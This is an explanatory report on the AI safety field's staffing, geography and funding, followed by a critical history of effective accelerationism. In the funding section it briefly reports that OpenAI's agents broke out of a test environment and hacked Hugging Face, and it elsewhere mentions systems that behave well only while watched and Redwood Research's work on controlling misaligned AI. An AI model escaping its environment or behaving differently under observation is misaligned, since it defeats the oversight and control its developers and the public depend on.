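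These accounts are compatible. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the field lacks senior researchers able to supervise others. An organisation without supervisors can't take on beginners, however talented, so it looks for people who need no supervision and often can't find them. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise reports that employers most want people who can lead work independently. On this evidence, the field has plenty of beginners but too few people to employ and guide them. Training more beginners helps only if some of them become supervisors, which takes years.

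AI may make the problem worse. The managers told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than juniors do, because senior engineers notice when the generated code is badly designed. The managers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS (2026) has since launched a residency of 6 to 24 months, long enough for researchers to develop their own agendas.

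### Where the field is

The San Francisco Bay Area is the field's main centre. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and METR, Constellation and MATS are in Berkeley. BlueDot moved from Cambridge to London in 2023, then moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

London comes second, with Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, GovAI and MATS's second office. People who want to influence American policy usually need to be in Washington, where GovAI first ran a fellowship cohort in 2025. Those who work on EU policy need to be in Brussels. The rest of continental Europe has scattered university groups and bootcamps but no dominant centre.

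English-language lists of safety organisations probably underrepresent China. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation led by Brian Tse, reports on Chinese safety research and connects it with work abroad. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened in 2024 under the researcher Zeng Yi, and Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have safety research groups. Neither paper count sorts authors by country, but Chinese universities publish many papers at the same conferences and probably account for part of the growth in papers from outside the dedicated safety organisations.

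Singapore is partly a meeting place. Tse and two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, joined Bengio, Tegmark and others in writing the 2025 Singapore Consensus on research priorities. Canada's strength is academic and centres on Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Mila led 46 safety papers by the three-conference project's count, second only to MATS with 48, although the counting rules favoured Mila over the companies. India's government announced a safety institute in January 2025 that distributes its work among universities and other partners.

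Government institutes differ too much in structure for their staff numbers to be directly comparable. In 2025 the British institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, twice McAleese's estimate. The European AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, including lawyers and economists. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, was much smaller than the British one. Singapore's institute is based at a university, and Canada's funds research through existing bodies, so other organisations employ many of the people who do their work.

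## Who pays for AI safety work

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, probably provide more than half of the money for AI safety work outside companies and governments. They give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It makes grants in about a dozen areas, including global health and farm animal welfare, and is by far the largest funder of AI safety.

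### From early grants to a billion dollars a year

Early funding was small by today's standards. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants totaled about $7 million. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. That year the Long-Term Future Fund also began making small grants to individuals and new projects. By the time it closed in August 2026, it had made just over 820 grants worth a little under $35 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field's funders by the grantmaking platform Manifund.

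For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund looked like a second major funder. After FTX collapsed, organisations that had counted on promised grants didn't get them, and some had to return money they had already received. People who had left other jobs because of FTX funding then had to compete for what remained. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the field's organisations still think of FTX when they consider the next wave of money.

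Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

It gives two reasons for the rush. Its staff think AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want the field's organisations to be large enough to use that money well when it comes. Organisations need months or years to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same sum in two years.

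Coefficient has changed its procedures to match, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The organisation says it still turns down good proposals and that staff time limits its giving more than anything else. It's too early to tell whether these faster decisions are as good as the slower ones.

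Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to the whole category in 2024. Resolution describes $108 million as a base, while the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient is its only funder for now. Resolution plans to use AI to do part of the theoretical work on alignment, and to find either methods that deserve more confidence or evidence of why alignment is hard. It also plans to pay well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, though it can't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff.

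### The other funders

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on 1 November 2026, lists 13 funders. The figures below cover only AI safety, as far as Manifund could separate it from the funders' other causes.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
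| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | Mostly estimates |
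| **Total** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". This covers biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people, as well as model safety. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants, and Manifund could find the names of only three people on the team.

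Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors, so much of the money it "moves" never passes through its own accounts. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, funds work on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, but its $100 million limit also covers animal welfare and other causes. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a sister foundation in Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China.

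Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Part-time recommenders assess the applications, and the donors decide what to pay. In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended $63 million for 114 organisations, up from an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Moskovitz joined as a second donor and covered $29 million of the total. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a similar process and hopes to run monthly rounds. Its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI.

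### What the totals are worth

The bulletin's columns add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, which would mean funding more than tripled in a year, but both totals need some correction.

Some of this money is counted twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, spread over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, which should reach about $11 million in 2026. AISTOF, a fund for urgent projects, made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, so they appear in both rows. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. Removing the double counting lowers the total by about $16 million, or less than 1%.

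Moskovitz and Tallinn supply money for several of the table's thirteen rows, so the table represents fewer than thirteen independent sources. Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons don't inflate the total, provided they are separate from what he gives through Coefficient.

Forecasts affect the 2026 total much more than duplicates do, and nearly $400 million of the published figure is based on targets, ceilings and guesses. A cautious version would count only the $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising and the $60 million that Astralis had raised by August. It would also keep Longview and Macroscopic at their 2025 levels and use a lower estimate of $25 million for AISTOF, from Manifund's own database of grants. With these changes and the duplicates removed, the total falls to about $1.45 billion. That is probably too low, since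 Longview expects to move substantially more money than it did in 2025.

The 2025 column has problems too. Manifund's $409 million figure for Coefficient is the sum of two public grant lists, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). Coefficient's own figure of $351 million covers only safety, security and fieldbuilding, yet it is larger than the whole AI list, so the public lists must leave some grants out. They also omit the $160 million for Resolution. The blank for Astralis does not mean zero, since Astralis paid out over $30 million in its first 18 months.

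Much of the money promised has not yet been paid. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is getting $68 million over three. Together with Resolution's, these grants come to almost $300 million, most of which will probably reach the organisations after 2026. The gap between money promised and money paid is wider at the OpenAI Foundation, which by late September had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million.

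Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. But over $1 billion for AI, $1 billion for the health charities that GiveWell recommends, and more than $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than $2.15 billion. Berger may have been counting payments while his AI team was counting commitments.

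Donors probably committed between $1.4 billion and $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026. Even the low end of that range is about two and a half times the total for 2025, though the cash that reached organisations could easily be under $1 billion. Manifund's database lists $3.5 billion in grants since 2007, including most of what donors have announced this year.

### Governments and companies

Public money is hard to add to this total because governments pay for safety work mainly by employing people. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charities contribute to it, but nobody has published how much each gave. In the United States, two research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, a programme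 that offers universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness.

The frontier companies don't publish what they spend on safety. Parmy Olson counted 373 safety staff at four of them. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and shares, those four spend very roughly $370 million on people, or two-thirds of the total in the 2025 column. Computing could add a little or a lot to that. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported the next year that the team never got it.

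Companies also give to outside researchers. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power over five years, which it values at $250 million, and Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, has set aside $5 million. The frontier companies' joint AI Safety Fund, which started with a little over $10 million in 2023, named its last grantees in December 2025 and seems to be winding down.

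### How much would be enough?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about $700 for every dollar the bulletin lists for 2025. The firms planned to spend much more in 2026, but less than three times as much, so the ratio has fallen. The comparison is a little unfair because data centres also serve hospitals and ordinary users, and safety researchers use them too. It shows how little money safety research has compared with the industry it studies, but not how much it should have.

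The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate how much spending is justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value American regulators put on a statistical life, around $10 million, which means that a typical person would pay about $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Avoiding a 1% chance is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to $5,000 to $10,000 per person per year, provided the spending removes the risk completely.

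Jones builds a model in which people give up some consumption to reduce the risk from AI, and each further dollar reduces it by less. The best amount to spend depends on how large the risk is, how soon it comes and how effectively spending reduces it. Under a wide range of assumptions, he finds that this amount is more than 1% of national income a year, even if people give no weight to future generations. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

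One per cent of American output is about $300 billion, roughly 160 times the bulletin's total for 2026. Even if the risk is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1%, the same arithmetic gives $50 to $100 a year per person, or $17 billion to $34 billion for the country, at least nine times what donors are giving.

The weak point in Jones's calculation is its assumption that spending reduces the risk. If it doesn't, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the danger. Nobody has measured how much a million dollars of interpretability research reduces the risk, and there are too few safety workers to spend $300 billion on, which would come to $120 million for each of the 2,500. The calculation gives good reason to think society would gain from spending far more if it knew how, but much less reason to think existing organisations could use the money.

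### The money from Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and trading began on the 19th. Its founders, its staff and the company have promised stock to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines the terms of these promises, and its figures come to almost $250 billion at the offer price.

| Promised by | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
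|---|---|---|
| Company, through its Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No timetable for paying it out |
| Staff, with the company's matching gifts | $66bn | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| Seven founders | $112bn | Pledges not binding; founders can't sell all their shares for up to 365 days |

Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. About half of the staff take part in the company's donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each one pledged by newer staff. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, a gift may go first to a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the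 money on.

The founders' promise is the largest and the least certain. Each has pledged 80% of their stake, but Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. They also won't lose control by giving. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that they hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes on most matters through a jointly owned company, and that a founder can stay in it after giving away 98% of their shares.

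These amounts all depend on the share price. In its first three trading sessions, the stock traded as high as $111.50 and closed as low as $87.64. Each one-dollar change in the price changes the value of the founders' pledges alone by about $1.4 billion.

It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic has said that the Public Benefit Fund may pay particular groups of people directly and help workers affected by AI. Charities that send cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are also preparing for donations. Coefficient, which expects to advise some of the new donors, is itself putting far more into health. Its commitments to GiveWell's charities have risen to $4.5 billion over three years, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026).

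But AI safety wouldn't need a large share. The staff's and founders' promises total about $178 billion at the offer price, and 1% of that is roughly the field's entire expected funding for 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. At her assumed payout rate of a tenth each year, they would add $37 billion a year to American giving, but that rate is optimistic. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give little at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

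### Does the money shape the field?

Critics inside the field worry that donors who owe their wealth to AI companies will pay for the kind of safety work those companies like. This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith, because someone who thinks no company should build superhuman AI is unlikely to have taken a job at Anthropic, and so won't have Anthropic shares to give away. The people who do have shares mostly believe careful companies can build such systems safely, so they will tend to support testing, interpretability and alignment research, which companies can use, over campaigns to stop those companies.

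PauseAI and MIRI, which both want to halt AI development, will probably receive little of the money, according to Transformer. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Funders do have many personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the company early.

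Still, a refusal to fund one group is weak evidence of a motive. American law forbids private foundations to support election campaigns and restricts their support for lobbying, so they would neglect some advocacy even if their donors owned no shares in AI companies. Tallinn also doesn't fit the critics' argument well, because his stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, few of which would please a company he has invested in.

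Donors can influence what people say as well as what they study. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". The organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The rule may be sensible, but protest groups that read it will be more careful about what they say.

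Accelerationists accuse rich donors of paying people to be afraid. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that professional AI risk experts are "paid to be doomers". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it.

Donors fund efforts to raise public alarm about AI as well as research. The Future of Life Institute funds people who make online videos about AI safety, and now prioritizes content about AI replacing people and escaping human control. Coefficient is the main funder of the news site Transformer, which discloses the connection. Without this money, the public would hear less about the risk of human extinction from AI.

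The charge gets the order of events wrong about where the fear comes from, though. Yudkowsky was arguing that AI could destroy humanity when his institute had almost no money, and the big donors came later because such arguments had persuaded them. The payments also can't show whether the warnings are correct, just as Andreessen isn't wrong merely because his own fortune depends partly on AI companies.

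TNW raises a more practical worry. It argues that as more of the money for safety work comes from AI fortunes, a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside checks on AI systems just when the need for them might be greatest. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, a Redwood researcher and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood was relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. For now the danger is limited because Coefficient's money still comes mostly from Facebook shares, though Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI.

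Berger argues that someone has to pay for AI safety work. He told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments won't move as fast as philanthropy can, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from them personally.

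Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 it adopted a policy of normally giving any shares it receives from these investments to a malaria charity straight away. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent. A funder with no shares in a company can't gain from a law that helps it, but the policy doesn't address donors who favour a company because they believe in it.

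Astralis takes no money from governments, political parties active in AI policy, or major AI companies and their employees. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch accepts money from AI companies. When Transformer asked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' staff. Astralis can refuse this money because it has over a dozen donors and none dominates. An organisation that wants to depend less on Coefficient has a harder choice, because the largest new source of money is the staff of the companies it may have to criticise.

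## Accelerationists

Accelerationists think most of this money does harm, because it pays people to slow down a technology that the world needs sooner. Many of their arguments and most of their slang come from effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"). A few pseudonymous Twitter users started e/acc in 2022, partly to make fun of effective altruism.

### From a joke to a manifesto

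The founders of e/acc got to know each other in Twitter's live audio rooms, often at three or four in the morning with five to twenty people present. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, recalls that they bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, in a later conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). A friend known as Zesty thought of the name. Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022 with a post he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history. On 10 July, Jezos and his main collaborator, bayeslord, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

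Bayeslord also gives a more serious reason for starting it. In the 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom argued that some future invention might be so destructive that only worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government could contain it. Bostrom was mainly describing what safety would require in such a world, but Bayeslord read this as a recommendation and grew alarmed as Sam Bankman-Fried gained political influence.

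In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google's parent company. It identified him partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Verdon described his double life soon afterwards on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He had left his job, moved back in with his parents, bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors and founded Extropic, which designs a new kind of AI hardware. His anonymous account had about 50,000 followers by then.

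The movement's better-known supporters included Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator. Many sympathisers didn't work on AI at all. The New Atlantis explains their interest as a reaction to years of public criticism of the technology industry, and mentions an informal poll in which e/acc's followers split about evenly between left and right.

Andreessen brought the movement to a wider audience and later spent money to advance its aims. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that manages tens of billions of dollars, and posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on its website on 16 October 2023. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, he says, only technology can sustain growth, and "everything good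 is downstream of growth". He describes a "demoralization campaign" against technology, conducted under names that include "existential risk" and "tech ethics". His "patron saints" include Jezos, bayeslord, the philosopher Nick Land, Adam Smith and the fictional character John Galt.

Andreessen denies in his manifesto that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is clearly right about the politics, since Andreessen opposes universal basic income, socialism and the precautionary principle. Andreessen also says he believes in free discourse, but he permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments, according to the wiki article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

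A month later OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts how journalists presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. The accelerationist label reached people who had never heard of Beff Jezos.

### What e/acc took from Nick Land

Land, a British philosopher, had been writing about acceleration since the 1990s. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) starts by distinguishing two kinds of feedback. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by correcting every drift. Land argues that capitalism does the opposite, because commerce and industry stimulate each other and each round of growth feeds the next. He writes of this process that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," and he sees no purpose in it except its own growth.

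Verdon and bayeslord adopted Land's idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, and Andreessen borrowed Land's name for it, the "techno-capital machine". They dropped Land's indifference to what happens to people. In the Twitter conversation, Andreessen said that Land's view made humans the machine's slaves. He corrected it with "It's actually good", and another speaker replied that this was what "effective" meant in the movement's name.

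In the manifesto, Andreessen supports this correction by arguing that by 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. But the machine depended on human workers throughout that period. Land's claim is about what happens when it no longer does, so the 2019 figures can't settle whether he is right.

Land also doesn't campaign for anything. In Lê, *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he agrees with the interviewer that asking whether someone is "for" acceleration misses the point. Some others use the word quite differently and have little to do with e/acc. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote an anti-capitalist accelerationist manifesto in 2013, and far-right militants who hope to bring about social collapse also call themselves accelerationists.

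### The argument from physics

Verdon's theory in the *Notes* runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of that energy.
2. Life is one such form. Evolution and intelligence make it better at finding energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms of the same kind, and markets direct resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation.
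4. People should therefore speed this process up and follow the "will of the universe", instead of trying to control it from above.

The starting point is a hypothesis by the physicist Jeremy England about how life began. It draws on results such as the Crooks fluctuation theorem. According to a simplified form of the theorem, a process that produces entropy ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely to run forwards as in reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is why a broken egg never reassembles itself.

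Jezos and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, which compares a process with its own reversal and doesn't show that a civilisation burning more energy is more probable than a different one burning less. The *Notes* also cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", which seems to conflate three related but separate results. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, suspects in *Effective obfuscation* that the physics is there to impress people who trust anything that sounds scientific.

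Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't tell anyone what to value. A reader made this point under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death would return nutrients to the ecosystem and the universe evidently wills it. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a thread on the effective altruists' forum, the movement's followers tend to answer that resisting the universe is pointless because you'll lose. But if that were true of slowing AI down, a movement to prevent it would be unnecessary.

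Verdon's own reply is more careful. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that physics makes a better future statistically likely, and that believing in it makes it even more likely. That leaves people a choice, so he needs another reason for them to choose growth. Energy use is a poor reason, because Bostrom's paperclip machine would also be very good at capturing energy. The *Notes* assure readers that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but give no evidence.

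### Does growth need the absence of rules?

The case for markets is stronger without the thermodynamics. Andreessen takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, so no central planner can collect it. A regulator deciding in advance which uses of AI are safe faces the same problem. Andreessen's best example of the damage from regulating in advance is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe.

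Aviation is a counterexample, since air travel grew enormously under strict safety rules, and passengers would probably have flown less without them. Rules can stifle an industry or help it grow, depending on what they require. Verdon's own example of the benefits of decentralisation depends on government. He praises the American response to Covid-19 over China's because each state set its own policy and could learn from the others. That is a case for many sets of rules, and it would support letting the states regulate AI as they choose.

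Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the rest goes to everyone else. This is a good reason to encourage inventors. But harms can fall on everyone else too, and a company that would bear only a small part of the damage from a disaster will take too many risks. Nordhaus, whom Andreessen also lists as a patron saint, is best known for recommending a tax on carbon emissions for this reason.

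Verdon's most original argument rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Verdon concludes that society should let many companies and models compete, and that regulation slows progress by making them alike. He accepts that more variance also means worse failures. Those failures hardly matter in a market for phone apps, because the bad apps disappear and the good ones spread. But selection only works if something survives, and there is only one human population. The argument is therefore a good one against rules for ordinary software, but not against precautions meant to prevent extinction.

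Verdon answers that extinction is very unlikely, at least in the sudden form that pessimists describe. After nearly a decade of using AI to engineer matter, he thinks a superhuman system would still need to learn about the physical world from slow experiments or simulations that require a lot of computation. This is a real objection to stories in which an AI masters nanotechnology overnight. If he is right, people would have more time, but they might still lose in the end.

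### Lives lost to delay, and China

Andreessen thinks caution about AI already does enormous harm. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, so any slowdown kills people AI would have saved, and he calls this "a form of murder". The argument has some merit, because nobody sees the patients who die waiting for a drug that doesn't exist yet. The number of lives at stake depends on how long the delay lasts, how much risk it removes and what it delays. For example, a law that requires extra tests for the largest general-purpose models need not hold up a program that reads X-rays.

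A related argument weighs the dangers of AI against the dangers it could remove. *The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention with Verdon and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, presents the goal as minimising total existential risk. AI adds a risk of its own but could help with others, such as pandemics. If it removes more risk than it adds, building it makes humanity safer. The reasoning is sound, and pessimists could accept it, but they would estimate a much higher risk from AI.

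The manifesto discusses rivalry with China only in general terms, claiming that liberal democracies that fall behind in technology will lose to autocratic rivals. Whether a pause would give China the lead depends mostly on whether the two countries could agree on one and check that it was kept. The argument also fits badly with the rest of e/acc, because the thermodynamic theory gives no reason to prefer American AI to Chinese AI, and publishing models openly, as Verdon wants, gives them to China as well.

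### Who should control AI?

E/acc's founders fear a small group monopolizing AI more than they fear AI itself. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". Someone who has made a system 99.9999% safe can always demand another nine, he said, and each one requires more surveillance. He objected in particular to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he feared would discourage independent programmers from working on open models.

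Bayeslord also argues that if everyone has access to AI models as their abilities grow, defences will improve at the same pace. If a few companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of society stays unprepared, and a criminal who gets hold of one has a huge advantage. This argument is plausible for spam and much hacking, but less so for biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once while defenders need years to make and distribute a vaccine.

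The suspicion that companies use safety as a weapon against competitors has some support. In 2026, the Chinese magazine 文化纵横 published *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘*, an interview with the legal scholar Zheng Ge. Its introduction reports that an OpenAI strategy executive suggested Washington create a lot of "regulatory risk" around Chinese open models, so that American companies would be afraid to use them.

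But markets can concentrate power even without regulation. In 2023 Verdon expected the big companies to run short of data and millions of small teams to overtake them. Bayeslord was less sure, and said that if larger models kept getting better, control would become more concentrated for a few years. They did, and only a few companies could afford to build the best ones. Open models have survived mainly because other large companies release them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. That weakens the American companies' hold on AI, but Moonshot is not the kind of small team Verdon expected to overtake them.

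### Would accelerationists accept the end of humanity?

Some accelerationists would accept that machines might succeed humans, and Verdon has said so fairly plainly in writing. The *Notes* say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They add that humans wouldn't exist if earlier species had feared their successors.

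In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of Verdon calls it a smear to conclude from this that he would welcome an AI that kills everyone. The defender says that Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness is worse, and that the real disagreement is about whether markets will keep AI aligned. This is a fair correction about what Verdon wants, but the thing he values here is consciousness, and conscious machines could supply that without us. People who want their grandchildren to inherit the earth have reason to be uneasy about a philosophy that treats this as optional.

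The founders say they support alignment research. In a post quoted by The New Atlantis, bayeslord wrote, "From now on I don't want to see a single tweet" denying it. They think of alignment as reliability engineering, which companies will pay for because customers want products that work. This demand is a good reason to expect chatbots that follow instructions, but a weaker reason to expect safety from systems that behave well only while someone is watching.

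Andreessen wants a future in which 50 billion or more people spread to other planets and machines work for them, unlike the post-human future Verdon envisions. In Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, he says AI is best understood as code. On that view, machines replacing humanity isn't something to welcome or fear, because software doesn't want anything.

E/acc differs from ordinary techno-optimism mainly in its view of machines succeeding humans. Verdon takes the possibility seriously and thinks it could turn out well, whereas Andreessen doesn't believe in the danger. Both oppose restrictions, but different evidence ought to change their minds. If an AI system pursued its own goals against its developers' wishes, that would be strong evidence against Andreessen's view but might fit Verdon's quite well.

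Defenders of open models are a separate group, and many have no interest in either philosophy. When American politicians considered restricting Chinese open models in the summer of 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter against a ban, according to 文化纵横. The companies wanted cheap AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models, said American businesses should use the Chinese ones. Someone can want both open models and strict safety laws. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" would speed up defensive technologies in particular.

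### What remains in 2026

By 2026 the online movement was much quieter, and some observers had pronounced it dead. They argued that e/acc had lost its appeal because it had succeeded. Believing in AI set people apart in 2023, but it no longer did once everyone was using it, and many early enthusiasts now worried about their jobs. Calling the movement dead is a little premature. *The Last Invention* called accelerationists "a rising movement" in November 2025, and Verdon was still making his case in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview for a documentary. Andreessen's firm reissued a podcast episode about the manifesto on New Year's Day. Nobody seems to have counted the movement's followers in 2023 or 2026, but use of the label has probably declined.

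The aims have lasted better. Maréchal (2026) argues in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that the belief in a moral duty to build superhuman AI as fast as possible has spread beyond the fringes of the industry. She is a harsh critic who calls it a cult, and one of her examples is SpaceX's pitch to investors, which isn't neutral evidence of what people believe. Still, a company wouldn't have put superintelligence at the centre of a share offering in 2022.

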